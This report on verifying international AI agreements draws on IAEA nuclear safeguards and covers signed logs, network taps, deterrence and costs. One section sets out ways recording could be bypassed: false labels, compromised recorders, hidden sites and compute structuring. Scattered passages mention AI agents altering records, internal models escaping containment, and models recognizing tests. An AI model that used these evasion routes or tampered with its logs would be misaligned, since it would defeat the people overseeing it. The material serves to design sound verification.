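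The agency's electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second and records when anyone opens the loop and for how long. A fine wire mesh lines the housing. If someone drills into it, the seal erases the keys it uses to sign and encrypt data, so the intruder can't forge its messages. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years holds enough power in reserve to erase the keys.

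### Signed data from a site the state controls

The equipment's data may travel over cables that belong to the site's operator. Each device therefore signs its data and adds a counter or timestamp, so that nobody can pass off last week's pictures as today's. Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that an adversary may benefit even from just reading the messages, and that managing the keys is also a challenge.

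In an example from the IAEA, an operator that knew an instrument's exact readings and margin of error could keep each false declaration within that margin and remove a little material at a time for years. Encryption is therefore used partly to keep the inspected site's operator from reading the data. Data from a current probe on an AI chip needs the same protection, because a developer that saw the detector's scores could adjust its hidden training until the scores looked normal.

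Some monitoring equipment belongs to the operator but serves both the operator and the IAEA, such as a network of 142 neutron detectors at one plutonium plant. A written joint-use arrangement sets out how the agency can rely on shared equipment and still reach its own conclusions. In cameras the agency began introducing in 2012, a sealed module holds the keys and all sensitive parts, and others can replace parts without affecting the authenticity of the data. Independent experts look for weaknesses in the agency's seals and unattended monitors. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the IAEA stops drawing conclusions from that device's data.

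If somebody held a photograph of a quiet storage hall in front of a camera that signs its images, every signature would still be valid. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect this. An attested logging program has the same weakness if it receives false labels from the developer's software.

The agency sometimes shares data with the state. Under a system introduced in 2009, it releases the data only after the operator or state has submitted its own matching declaration, so the operator cannot copy its declaration from the agency's measurements.

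The host state also wants assurance that the equipment sends nothing else. Under the agency's policy, states have a right to know what kind of information the equipment transmits and to have the data encrypted, and the agency must treat the data as confidential. These rules protect against eavesdroppers and careless handling, but they would not reassure a state that suspected the camera of hiding messages in its encrypted output. Signing the data without encrypting them would let the state read the data but not change them, though the operator would then see the exact readings. The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centers avoids this choice by sending only hashes, which the developer can recompute.

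### How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion

The agency bases its timing on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It calls this the conversion time. In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA set these goals:

| Material | Amount that might be enough for a bomb | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
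| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process with substitute materials, and made the bomb's other parts. Detection should take about as long as conversion, but the match is loose, since the month allowed for detection is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal. The agency may also accept longer detection times in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

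An AI agreement could use the IAEA's reasoning but not its numbers. The conversion times in the 2022 glossary are the same as in the 2001 edition because working with plutonium still takes about as long. For AI research, though, the tolerable detection delay may shrink every time a better model comes out. The nuclear goals also leave out the time a dispute and a response would take.

### Iran since 2021

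In February 2021, Iran ended the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only in return for sanctions relief. From September, inspectors could replace the storage media, which stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. In June 2022, when the IAEA's board criticized Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA did not get the recordings.

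Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But they had lost continuity of knowledge about the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They could count the installed centrifuges, but could not tell from that how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Even if Iran had handed over every recording, that would have filled the gap only up to June 2022.

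In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

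More nuclear sites came under attack in the war that began in February 2026. That November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

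Signatures and seals could have shown whether anyone had altered the recordings in Iran's custody, but only if Iran had handed the recordings over. They could not recover images that were never taken or compel Iran to release the ones it held.

A treaty log would have the same limits. If a developer stopped cooperating the day after job 60518, nobody else could read that day's entries, even from an encrypted copy abroad, unless the decryption keys had also left the developer's control. An agreement could split those keys among several states, which would combine them if the developer withdrew. The developer would probably resist, since a political quarrel could then expose its secrets.

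### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips resemble nuclear material more than the work of research agents does:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Agents' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by item and weight | Yes, by item | They can count log entries, but not ideas |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, and the original stays in place |
| How does it move? | By crane and truck | By truck | Over a network, in seconds |
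| Can an instrument distinguish forbidden from permitted use? | Often, by measuring enrichment | Only roughly | No |
| What can inspectors do after a gap? | Measure it again | Count them again | Read whatever records survive |

According to Harack, chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical, but making credible claims about rules for computations is a fundamentally new problem compared with earlier agreements on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies the nuclear approach directly to chips. Inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure they stayed in their declared data centers. Such methods could confirm the invented site's 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day, but not how much of that time went to capabilities research.

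The clearest difference is that data can be copied. Removing 25 kilograms of uranium from a store leaves it 25 kilograms short. A 400-gigabit link could send a one-terabyte copy of R5 to another building in 20 seconds, and an inspector who checked the original afterwards would find nothing missing.

Nuclear technology also has permitted and forbidden uses, but instruments can often measure the difference. Most power reactors use uranium that contains less than 20% uranium-235, the level at which the IAEA classes it as highly enriched. Someone who wants bomb material has to change the material itself, whereas R5 can switch from safety to capabilities research without any change to its weights or chips.

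A broken seal does not prove that anyone has taken material, so after a gap in monitoring the IAEA ultimately settles the question by verifying the material itself. AI inspectors would lack this remedy. If the network taps at the invented site failed for a day, inspectors could confirm that all 100,000 accelerators were still there, but not what they had computed that day. Lost records of research are more like the missing history of Iran's centrifuge production. Backup copies and a second recorder are therefore more important for monitoring research than for monitoring a drum of plutonium.

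### Practices worth borrowing

The agency tests each unattended monitoring system at its headquarters for at least 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits, and installs it only if it runs the whole time without failure. Whitlock also describes a project in Japan in which the agency worked with the facility's operator and the state on both independent and shared equipment. Rival states could likewise test network taps together on a small rack of chips. The agency planned to replace one generation of cameras over the period from 2012 to 2020. AI hardware changes much faster, so monitoring equipment should depend as little as possible on the model of chip it monitors.

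Dual custody also applies to data centers. An operator's staff may attach an electronic seal themselves if an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. A similar rule could let a developer's technicians replace a broken tap without waiting for a foreign inspector. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices that do not share a failure mode, such as a seal and a camera. A data center might pair a network tap with a current probe.

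A tap would have to report on its health every few minutes, or a developer could disable it, run a job and blame a power cut. The agency's remote systems report every night on their batteries, storage, faults and signs of tampering, and technicians may take up to three working days to review the reports. That would be too slow for a job like 60518, which lasted six hours. The agency also keeps some faults secret until someone has repaired them, because a cheat who knew that a backup battery was dead would know when to cut the power.

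The agency's handling of anomalies may be its most useful practice. The 2001 glossary lists in advance what may count as an anomaly, including denial of access, tampering with equipment, and a discrepancy large enough to involve a bomb's worth of material. Inspectors do not have to prove a diversion before treating one of these as an anomaly. An AI agreement could likewise treat a missing hash or a refusal to open a record as an anomaly in itself. For Rule A, it could also set the number of unexplained accelerator-hours that counts as an anomaly, but Rule B has no natural minimum because one small experiment can break it.

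In the IAEA's near-real-time system, software confirms that an operator's declarations match the data from the monitoring equipment before the operator welds a canister of spent fuel shut. A data center could require the same check before other actions that can't be undone, such as deleting stored traffic or the saved state of a training job.

Environmental sampling has no good equivalent in data centers. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths and can find tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that reveal undeclared work. A secret training run leaves no such residue, and if its operators erase the disks before an inspector arrives, the inspector may find only ordinary chips.

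## How recording could be bypassed and what would catch it

An inspector who finds only ordinary chips and empty disks cannot tell an honest site from one that has hidden its work well. The other checks make hiding harder, but each depends on an assumption about the prover, and a cheat needs only one of these assumptions to be false:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
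| The prover has declared all its chips | A secret site | Chip sales records, power use, satellites, tips | Small sites, and perhaps a large one |
| The log covers everything those chips do | Jobs without entries | Balancing accelerator-hours, current probes | Work that fits within the margin of error |
| The recorder is honest | Compromised chips or software, or false input | Network taps, a second record, replay | A compromise of every recorder at once |
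| The labels are true | Capabilities research labeled as safety research | Review of whole projects, tracing results to their use | Borderline projects |
| Exemptions are narrow | Restricted work in an exempt category or below a size threshold | Adding up related jobs, counting exempt chips against the limit | Whatever the exempt chips do |
| Restricted work cannot move elsewhere | Other companies' models, people, small sites | Other providers' records, interviews, a search for unexplained progress | Ideas that leave no record |

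Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the verifier would catch false labels 20% of the time and everything else 95% of the time, its overall chance of catching the cheat is about 20%, and better network taps would not raise it. Small violations can also add up. A developer that hid 3% of its compute by each of three routes would hide 9% in total, even if each gap looked like ordinary error.

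According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. R5 would be doing this if it served customers openly but secretly did capabilities research during its first 14 days. If the developer disabled the recorders, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To hide the violation, the developer would have to make the verifier's own equipment produce false records that also pass later checks.

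### Chips that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a rough limit on how large a secret site could be. It reports that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which leaves around a million untraced, enough for ten sites the size of the hypothetical one. The paper describes a hidden site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s as difficult to build but does not rule it out.

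Such a site would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centers in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the site would stand out on a power grid, although a state might run it from a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need only about 1.3 megawatts.

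Hiding a data center in an unusual place can create new witnesses, such as the people hired to build it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a data center on the seabed. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience building one, so if a state hired such a company, the company's staff could report the project.

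A state could also spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site might expose the rest, because inspectors may find evidence of its links to them. This would not help against small independent experiments, since their sites don't need to communicate.

### Work below a threshold

States have often technically complied with a limit while defeating its purpose. For example, Germany designed its "pocket battleships" around the tonnage limit in the Treaty of Versailles. An AI developer could similarly split or disguise a large job so that no part of it triggers a reporting rule. This is called compute structuring, after the money laundering practice of splitting large payments for the same reason.

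Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect structuring by comparing records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that each knows its customers, and that all report large jobs to a central body. They aim to make evasion slow rather than impossible. If a cheat needs three years or more to train a model that others train in months, they regard the result as effectively safe because the model will be out of date.

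This is a good defense against a customer who deceives an honest cloud company. It is much weaker if the developer owns the data center or the government has told the cloud companies to cooperate with it. It also does not help with Rule B, because a small experiment can be useful without being part of a larger run.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A developer whose model is in its waiting period could use another company's model to do the research. The other company's records would show the requests, so an agreement should cover every provider of capable models, not just the developer under suspicion.

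R5 could also advise an employee, who then writes the code and launches the job. If R5 ran on a recorded machine, the log would include the conversation, but not what the employee then did on paper or at another site.

Small sites remain the hardest case, but Scher gives two reasons why they may not be enough for a secret project. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the project eventually needs more chips to find out which of its ideas are good. It may also want to use those ideas in a large training run, and the largest clusters are the easiest to monitor. Reviewers could examine the code of every large run for new methods. If R6's training used a method that no declared experiment had tested, the developer would have to explain where it came from.

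Scher also suggests testing finished models for gains that the declared compute and research cannot explain. Researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, and some models recognize when someone is testing them. An unexplained gain is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of a breach. Neither check works on a model that the developer trains and uses entirely in secret.

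### Who is doing the hiding

The right defense depends on whether a state, a company or an AI agent is falsifying the record.

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together. The government can order a chipmaker to weaken a chip, a cloud company to falsify its records and a national auditor to approve the result. It can also imprison anyone who reveals this. A rival therefore needs evidence from equipment it controls, physical inspections and its own intelligence services.

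A company that deceives its own government is in a much weaker position, because the government can search its offices, question its staff under oath and obtain records from its suppliers. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the compute disclosures in financial statements, where false reports carry penalties. They concede that executives might still lie, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge, but they expect liability to make chief executives and boards check their own companies to avoid signing something false. Scher suggests also requiring signatures from at least five employees in different divisions, which would be cheap but would not stop a highly competent adversary.

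If an agent alters records without its operator's knowledge, the operator is a victim and could become an ally of the verifier. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, refers to recent cases in which AI companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. The developer's control of the log helps in such cases, provided the agent does not control it too. The independent records that Zhao and colleagues call for, such as those of a permission server and a gateway, are therefore a strong defense. They also want each permission to name the exact action, so that an agent with approval for one job cannot use it for another. R5's permission would then have to specify train.py's hash and the 512 accelerators. Zhao and colleagues say that even with all these records, an auditor cannot rule out that an action bypassed every recorded path.

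Such records would not protect against a dishonest developer, because the developer also controls the server and the gateway. A developer could falsify an entry and blame R5. An agreement could remove this excuse by holding developers responsible for whatever their agents do to the records.

### When cheating does not pay

No combination of checks will catch every violation, but a cheat that fears exposure may not need to face certain detection. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either that a party follows the rules or that it may break them in any way it likes. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied the case in between, a party that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain. Cheating is deterred when

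*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose the developer uses R5 to launch job 60518 and records the launch as R4's work. The developer gains five days of research from the breach, but loses 60 days of capabilities research as a penalty if the verifier proves it. Both durations are invented. The developer should refrain if the verifier's chance of proving the breach is above 5/60, or about 8.3%.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the sampling method. Sampling 3,200 random log entries a day gives only a 0.004% chance of detection, so the cheater's expected loss is about 0.002 days and cheating is worthwhile. Sampling accelerator-hours instead raises the chance to 98% and the expected loss to about 59 days.

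Repeated cheating raises both the chance of detection and the total gain. Suppose a one-hour experiment on eight chips gains the developer one day and has a 1% chance of detection, with a fixed penalty of 60 days. The expected penalty is 0.6 days, so the experiment is worth the risk. A hundred such experiments would gain 100 days and have a 63% chance of being detected at least once, but the expected penalty would be only 38 days. The penalty should therefore grow with the number of breaches, and detecting one breach should lead to a search for others.

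Deterrence also has limits that better sampling cannot remove:

- **The gain may be enormous.** Because *p* cannot exceed 1, even certain detection fails to deter when *G* is larger than *C*. A state that expected a permanent military advantage would not care about a 60-day penalty. Only stopping the work in time would help.
- **A cheat can practice.** Cankaya warns that a state could secretly test attacks on a copy of the monitoring system. If an attack went unnoticed in 1,000 realistic trials, the state could be 95% confident that its chance of detection was below about 0.3%. The expected cost would then be less than 0.2 days.
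- **A mismatch may look like a fault.** If the developer could explain away 11 out of 12 detected breaches, the expected cost in the example would fall from 59 days to 4.9, slightly less than the gain.

Practicing a bypass on a copy of the monitoring system is of limited use, because a real attempt has to defeat all the layers at once. The copy also cannot include checks that nobody has invented yet, or an employee who might talk. The size of the potential gain from a bypass is a more serious problem, because it depends on what AI can do rather than on the quality of the monitoring.

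### Fault, company or state

A pattern of mismatches can have a clear cause even if no single mismatch is ever explained. Suppose tests show that honest equipment fails one check in 10,000. At 3,200 checks a day, the verifier should expect about 10 failures a month. If the failures are independent, the chance of 25 or more in a month is roughly one in 40,000. The verifier would also have reason to be suspicious if the failures mostly affected new models. This method requires both sides to agree on the normal failure rate beforehand, and it would not expose a developer that needed to fake only one fault.

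Once the verifier has ruled out a fault, it still has to decide whether a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they should notice sooner than a foreign verifier would. If a government reports a company, the company is probably to blame, but the government may be complicit if it stays silent about a violation it should have noticed. However, a government could protect itself by reporting a company it had secretly encouraged, and an honest government could miss a well-hidden violation.

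The verifier may also need to convince other states. Cryptography has the same problem. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in Aumann and Lindell's original model, an honest party could detect cheating but not prove it to anyone else. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi extended the model so that the honest party could produce a proof any third party can check.

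Some evidence from a treaty log would be publicly checkable. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the developer would prove a breach to anyone who trusts the signing key. A missing hash is weaker evidence, because the verifier could have discarded it. An alarm from a sensor that only the verifier trusts is weaker still. Where possible, an agreement should therefore attach its heaviest penalties to breaches that leave publicly checkable evidence.

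### Leaders who explain the evidence away

Even conclusive evidence has no effect until somebody acts on it. A president may accept an excuse that the records contradict in order to save the agreement, avoid a crisis or protect trade with the rival. *AI 2040* imagines some failures in which the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. The IAEA has a similar limit, because it mainly refers apparent violations to states and leaves enforcement to them.

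Escalating on ambiguous technical evidence is also dangerous. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against it. An agreement that removed all human judgment might lead to a confrontation over a software bug.

The objection is largely correct, since no log can force a government to respond. Fixing the rules and penalties in advance would leave less room for excuses. The verifier could also send every verdict to several states at once, so that no single leader could suppress it. A government could still choose not to act under either measure, but its allies would know that it had ignored a verdict.

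### What people can add

People can reveal violations that every technical layer has missed. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three can cover any of the routes in the first table, and they need no new technology. They also help protect the equipment, because a state that wants to weaken a chip or tamper with a tap needs people to do it, and those people could report it.

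A whistleblower needs to know what the developer has declared. An engineer who sees R5 doing capabilities research on 9 March has nothing to report without knowing that the developer declared the work as safety research. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees view some of the developer's declarations in confidence. They also want employees to meet the verifier's representatives regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence employees.

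Rewards for informants may help too. Scher's model is a US program that pays people who report securities law violations 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. For informants in an authoritarian state, asylum for the whole family may matter more than money.

In interviews, the verifier can ask about purposes the log cannot show, such as why somebody approved job 60518. To hide a violation, several employees would have to tell the same false story and remember its details. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Lie detectors would add little at present, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside employees at labs and data centers.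 The United States has had resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

Automation weakens these layers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If agents did nearly all the work and only ten people knew, the chance would be less than 10%. Those ten would probably be the people the developer trusted most. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. They also mention training the AI agents that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A developer could remove this behavior, but the person assigned to remove it might tell someone.

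Intelligence services can work without the prover's cooperation, which makes them the main defense against a secret site run by a state. Their evidence is hard to share because doing so may expose a source. A challenge inspection, held at short notice at a place the accuser chooses, could turn a secret tip into evidence that other states can examine. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such an inspection and does not let the inspected state refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

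## What recording costs

Interviews and rewards for informants cost little compared with a data center. Storing all the output of 20,000 accelerators costs less than one might expect, because most of it is text, which takes up little space.

### Storing the tokens

The invented site's agents produce 1.73 trillion tokens a day. Four bytes can identify any token in a model's vocabulary, so a day's output fits in about 7 terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues assume a much bulkier format, in which the server sends each token of a customer's reply separately in about 200 bytes of packaging. They price storage at €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, as of early 2026.

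| | 4 bytes per token | 200 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 7 terabytes | 346 terabytes |
| One year | 2.5 petabytes | 126 petabytes |
| Drives for a year's output | About 90 | About 4,500 |
| Price of the drives | €45,000 | €2.3 million |

Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s works out to $30,000 per chip, or $3 billion for the site's 100,000 accelerators. Even in the bulkier format, the drives to store a year's output would cost less than 0.1% of that. Servers, electricity and a second copy abroad would add to the cost, but even if they made storage ten times as expensive, it would still cost less than 1% as much as the chips.

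The developer could save 98% of the space by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging, which is nearly the same each time. But the taps' hashes cover the packaging too, so a rebuilt version with one wrong character would fail a challenge.

These figures leave out what the agents read. For customers, Cankaya and colleagues treat prompts as negligible because each arrives as a single object, without packaging around every token. Agents' prompts take more space because the harness sends the whole history again with every call. Suppose a run makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens of new material. Its prompts contain

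1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million tokens,

but only 100,000 of those are new. Storing each piece once, with a list of the pieces in each prompt, also saves about 98%.

The developer could go further and delete the model's replies, keeping only the inputs and settings needed to generate them again. This seems not to be worthwhile, because it would save at most €45,000 a year on drives, and the developer would fail a challenge whenever a rerun produced a different reply.

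### Hashes, saved states and traffic between chips

The log entries themselves take up very little space. Each entry is 512 bytes in the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built. At that size, 80 million entries a day come to about 15 terabytes a year, or roughly half a drive.

The taps' hashes can take up more space than the text. If every packet held one token and had its own 32-byte hash, the verifier would receive 55 terabytes of hashes a day, eight times the size of the bare tokens. One hash for every 100 packets would reduce this to about half a terabyte. Larger groups save more space but make each check take more work. In an extreme example from Cankaya and colleagues, a single hash covers a month of traffic, and checking it requires recomputing the whole month.

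Training could need far more storage. The site's other logged jobs use 528,000 accelerator-hours a day, equal to about 172 jobs the size of job 60518. Suppose each job saves its one-terabyte state 60 times so that a verifier can replay one segment. The saved states would fill 10.3 petabytes a day, and drives to hold a year of them would cost about €67 million. The developer could instead commit to hashes of the states, wait for the verifier's daily draw, and delete the unselected states after three days. The drives would then cost only about €550,000, but the verifier could not go back to the deleted states if doubts arose a year later.

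Storing all the traffic between chips would be too expensive. At full capacity, a 256-chip unit would exchange enough data with other units in one day to fill drives worth about €40 million. The unit itself costs about $12 million, according to Cankaya.

### Delays and lost computing time

Writing a tamper-evident log hardly slows an agent down. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, totaling 38 events, and their full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging. Zhang measured 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, most of it spent writing to storage. Both delays are tiny compared with the roughly 30 seconds it takes to generate a 1,000-token reply at a typical speed.

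Zhang's prototype would still need changes to handle a large site. To prove that one entry is in the log, it loads every hash in the tree, which took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries. At that rate, a proof for a day's log at the invented site would take more than two and a half minutes. Zhang also tried a log of 100,000 entries but found the test impractical because the program reloads the hashes each time it adds an entry. Loading only the hashes that a proof needs would solve this.

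Hashing at network speed also looks manageable. In the bulkier format, the agents' output comes to 32 gigabits a second, less than a tenth of what Cankaya expects a mid-range FPGA to handle. It is less clear whether packet headers can be rewritten fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the active warden in Python, and the simulation handled only 39 megabits a second, about 800 times too slow for this site. However, the reprogrammed switch from Rice University handled links of 100 gigabits a second.

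The overhead of confidential computing is the hardest to estimate. Cankaya says it measurably reduces throughput on Nvidia's Hopper chips but gives no percentage. Throughput falls because data traveling between the main processor and the AI chip pass through a buffer, where software encrypts them. Newer chips can encrypt data on the connection itself, but only if the processor supports this too. Cankaya expects servers will not be able to exchange encrypted data with little overhead before Nvidia's Rubin generation.

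Losing even 1% of throughput across the site is like switching off 1,000 accelerators worth $30 million, over ten times the price of the drives. If an agreement requires only an attested log, the developer can run the logging servers in enclaves and keep the AI chips running at full speed.

Some other checks also use computing time. Wiping each server's memory every ten minutes would take about 9% of its computing time, and proving one reply token in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computation needed for inference.

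### Taps and gateways

Cankaya's cost estimates for taps depend mainly on where the taps are placed. The last column applies his percentages to the invented site, which would cost about $4.7 billion at his price per unit.

| Location | Share of the site's cost | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | About 0.01% | About $500,000 |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | $14–23 million |
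| Links between chips, sampled at random | 0.2–1.5% | $9–70 million |

The boundary estimate is for a site with 200,000 chips and allows for 100 times the traffic that customers' replies would produce. The site would need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Cankaya compares this with the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

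The estimates for the other two locations are less certain, because they assume that optical splitters will work on very fast links. If a storage network uses the wrong kind of optical fiber, replacing the transceivers would add about $40,000 per unit, or 0.3%. Copper links are not in the table. Cankaya expects that tapping them would be costly and that production could not start for at least a year.

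In his overview, Cankaya sets a target for the whole system of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and for taps alone of less than 5%. Ideally, each would be below 1%. He bases these targets on what he expects governments and companies to accept, and nobody has built a full system to test them. Taps at all three locations would cost between 0.5% and 2%, which is within both upper limits but may exceed the 1% ideal.

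A Secure Gateway Device would cost more than a simple tap because it also rewrites headers and duplicates its checks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they expect the parts to add comparatively little. They do not estimate the cost of equipping a full site.

### Reading the log

Reading the log costs much more than storing it. An AI classifier might, for example, have to read every transcript to sort the site's work by purpose. Models read faster than they write. Cankaya quotes figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose eight-chip servers read about 73,700 tokens a second, five times the roughly 14,800 they write.

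If the classifier were about as large as the agents' model, reading everything that 20,000 accelerators wrote would therefore take about 4,000 accelerators. These would make up 4% of the site and have chips worth $120 million. The number would probably be higher, because DeepSeek's reading speed includes text that its servers had already processed, and the classifier would also have to read the tool results. A smaller classifier would be cheaper but might not be capable of interpreting the research.

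Random samples take far less work to read. A person who reads ten tokens a second for eight hours a day gets through 288,000 tokens, so 3,200 sampled replies a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would occupy about 11 readers. But a reply may make little sense without its prompt. If each prompt had 100,000 tokens, reading both would take more than 1,100 people. People could therefore read only the few cases that software had flagged, and the amount of work would depend on how many it flagged by mistake.

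### Downtime and false alarms

A failed boundary tap can disconnect the machines behind it from their users. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit serving customers could earn $100,000 a day, from 50 billion tokens at $2 per million. The invented site has the equivalent of 176 such units serving customers, so an hour without a connection would cost it about $730,000 in revenue. That is more than the boundary taps cost, so a spare set would pay for itself by preventing one such outage.

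Optical splitters weaken the signal on the working cable, and measurements from Meta's data centers suggest that some links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects that diverting even a tenth of the light would measurably raise the failure rate across a large site. A brief fault on one link can disrupt a training job that runs on many chips, so these disruptions may cost more than the splitters themselves.

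False alarms could cost more than the equipment. Suppose ten checks a month fail when no violation has occurred, and the verifier responds to each failure by freezing 512 accelerators for a day. If those chips could otherwise have served customers, each freeze would cost $200,000, for a total of $24 million a year. Investigating first and freezing only after repeated failures would save most of this money, but a real violation could continue for longer.

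### Staff and test equipment

Someone also has to guard the taps and inspect them. One guard post needs 168 hours of cover a week, or about five people allowing for holidays and illness, so ten posts would need about 50. Cankaya suggests that guards should have diverse backgrounds, and that the developer may want the same for inspectors, so that they watch each other. This makes them harder to bribe but also harder to recruit.

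Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, according to IFP, which calls even that count optimistic. Guards are easier to find than engineers who can design an active warden or try to defeat one. In the near term, the shortage of specialists may therefore be a bigger constraint than money.

Those specialists also need advanced AI hardware to practice on, and IFP describes access to it as a major bottleneck. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. IFP wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment to shared testbeds. Competing teams would run real workloads there under mock agreements, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP cautions that these contests may not show how the parts work together in a full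 data center at acceptable cost, which is one reason it also wants a pilot site.

Governments would need their own experts too. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and had previously proposed a staff of 184. The money would cover much more than verification. One such body could serve every site in the country, so its budget would not have to grow in proportion to the number of chips.

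### What a smaller developer would pay

The costs of storage, taps and reading the full log grow roughly in proportion to the size of the site, but the number of random checks does not. This favors large developers, as a comparison with a site of 1,000 accelerators shows. The salary figure of $150,000 a person is invented.

| Cost | 100,000 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| The site itself | $4.7 billion | $47 million |
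| Drives for a year of agents' output, in the bulkier format | €2.3 million | €23,000 |
| Taps at all three locations | $24–94 million | $240,000–940,000 |
| Auditing environment of three racks | $9 million | $9 million |
| One guard post for a year | $750,000 | $750,000 |

The auditing environment would add about 0.2% to the price of the large site and 19% to the price of the small one, and the second figure is nearly twice Cankaya's upper limit for the whole system. Slower machines would reduce the cost, since replay does not have to keep pace with customer requests. Several small developers could also share one environment, as in Harack's proposal for a jointly verified data center, if they were willing to let their secrets leave their own sites. Developers that rent chips from a cloud company could rely on that company's taps.

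Who bears these fixed costs affects both competition and security. One of IFP's criteria for near-term policy is to avoid regulation that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Exempting small sites would save their owners money, but an exempt site with 1,000 accelerators could run 125 useful eight-chip experiments at once without having to record them.
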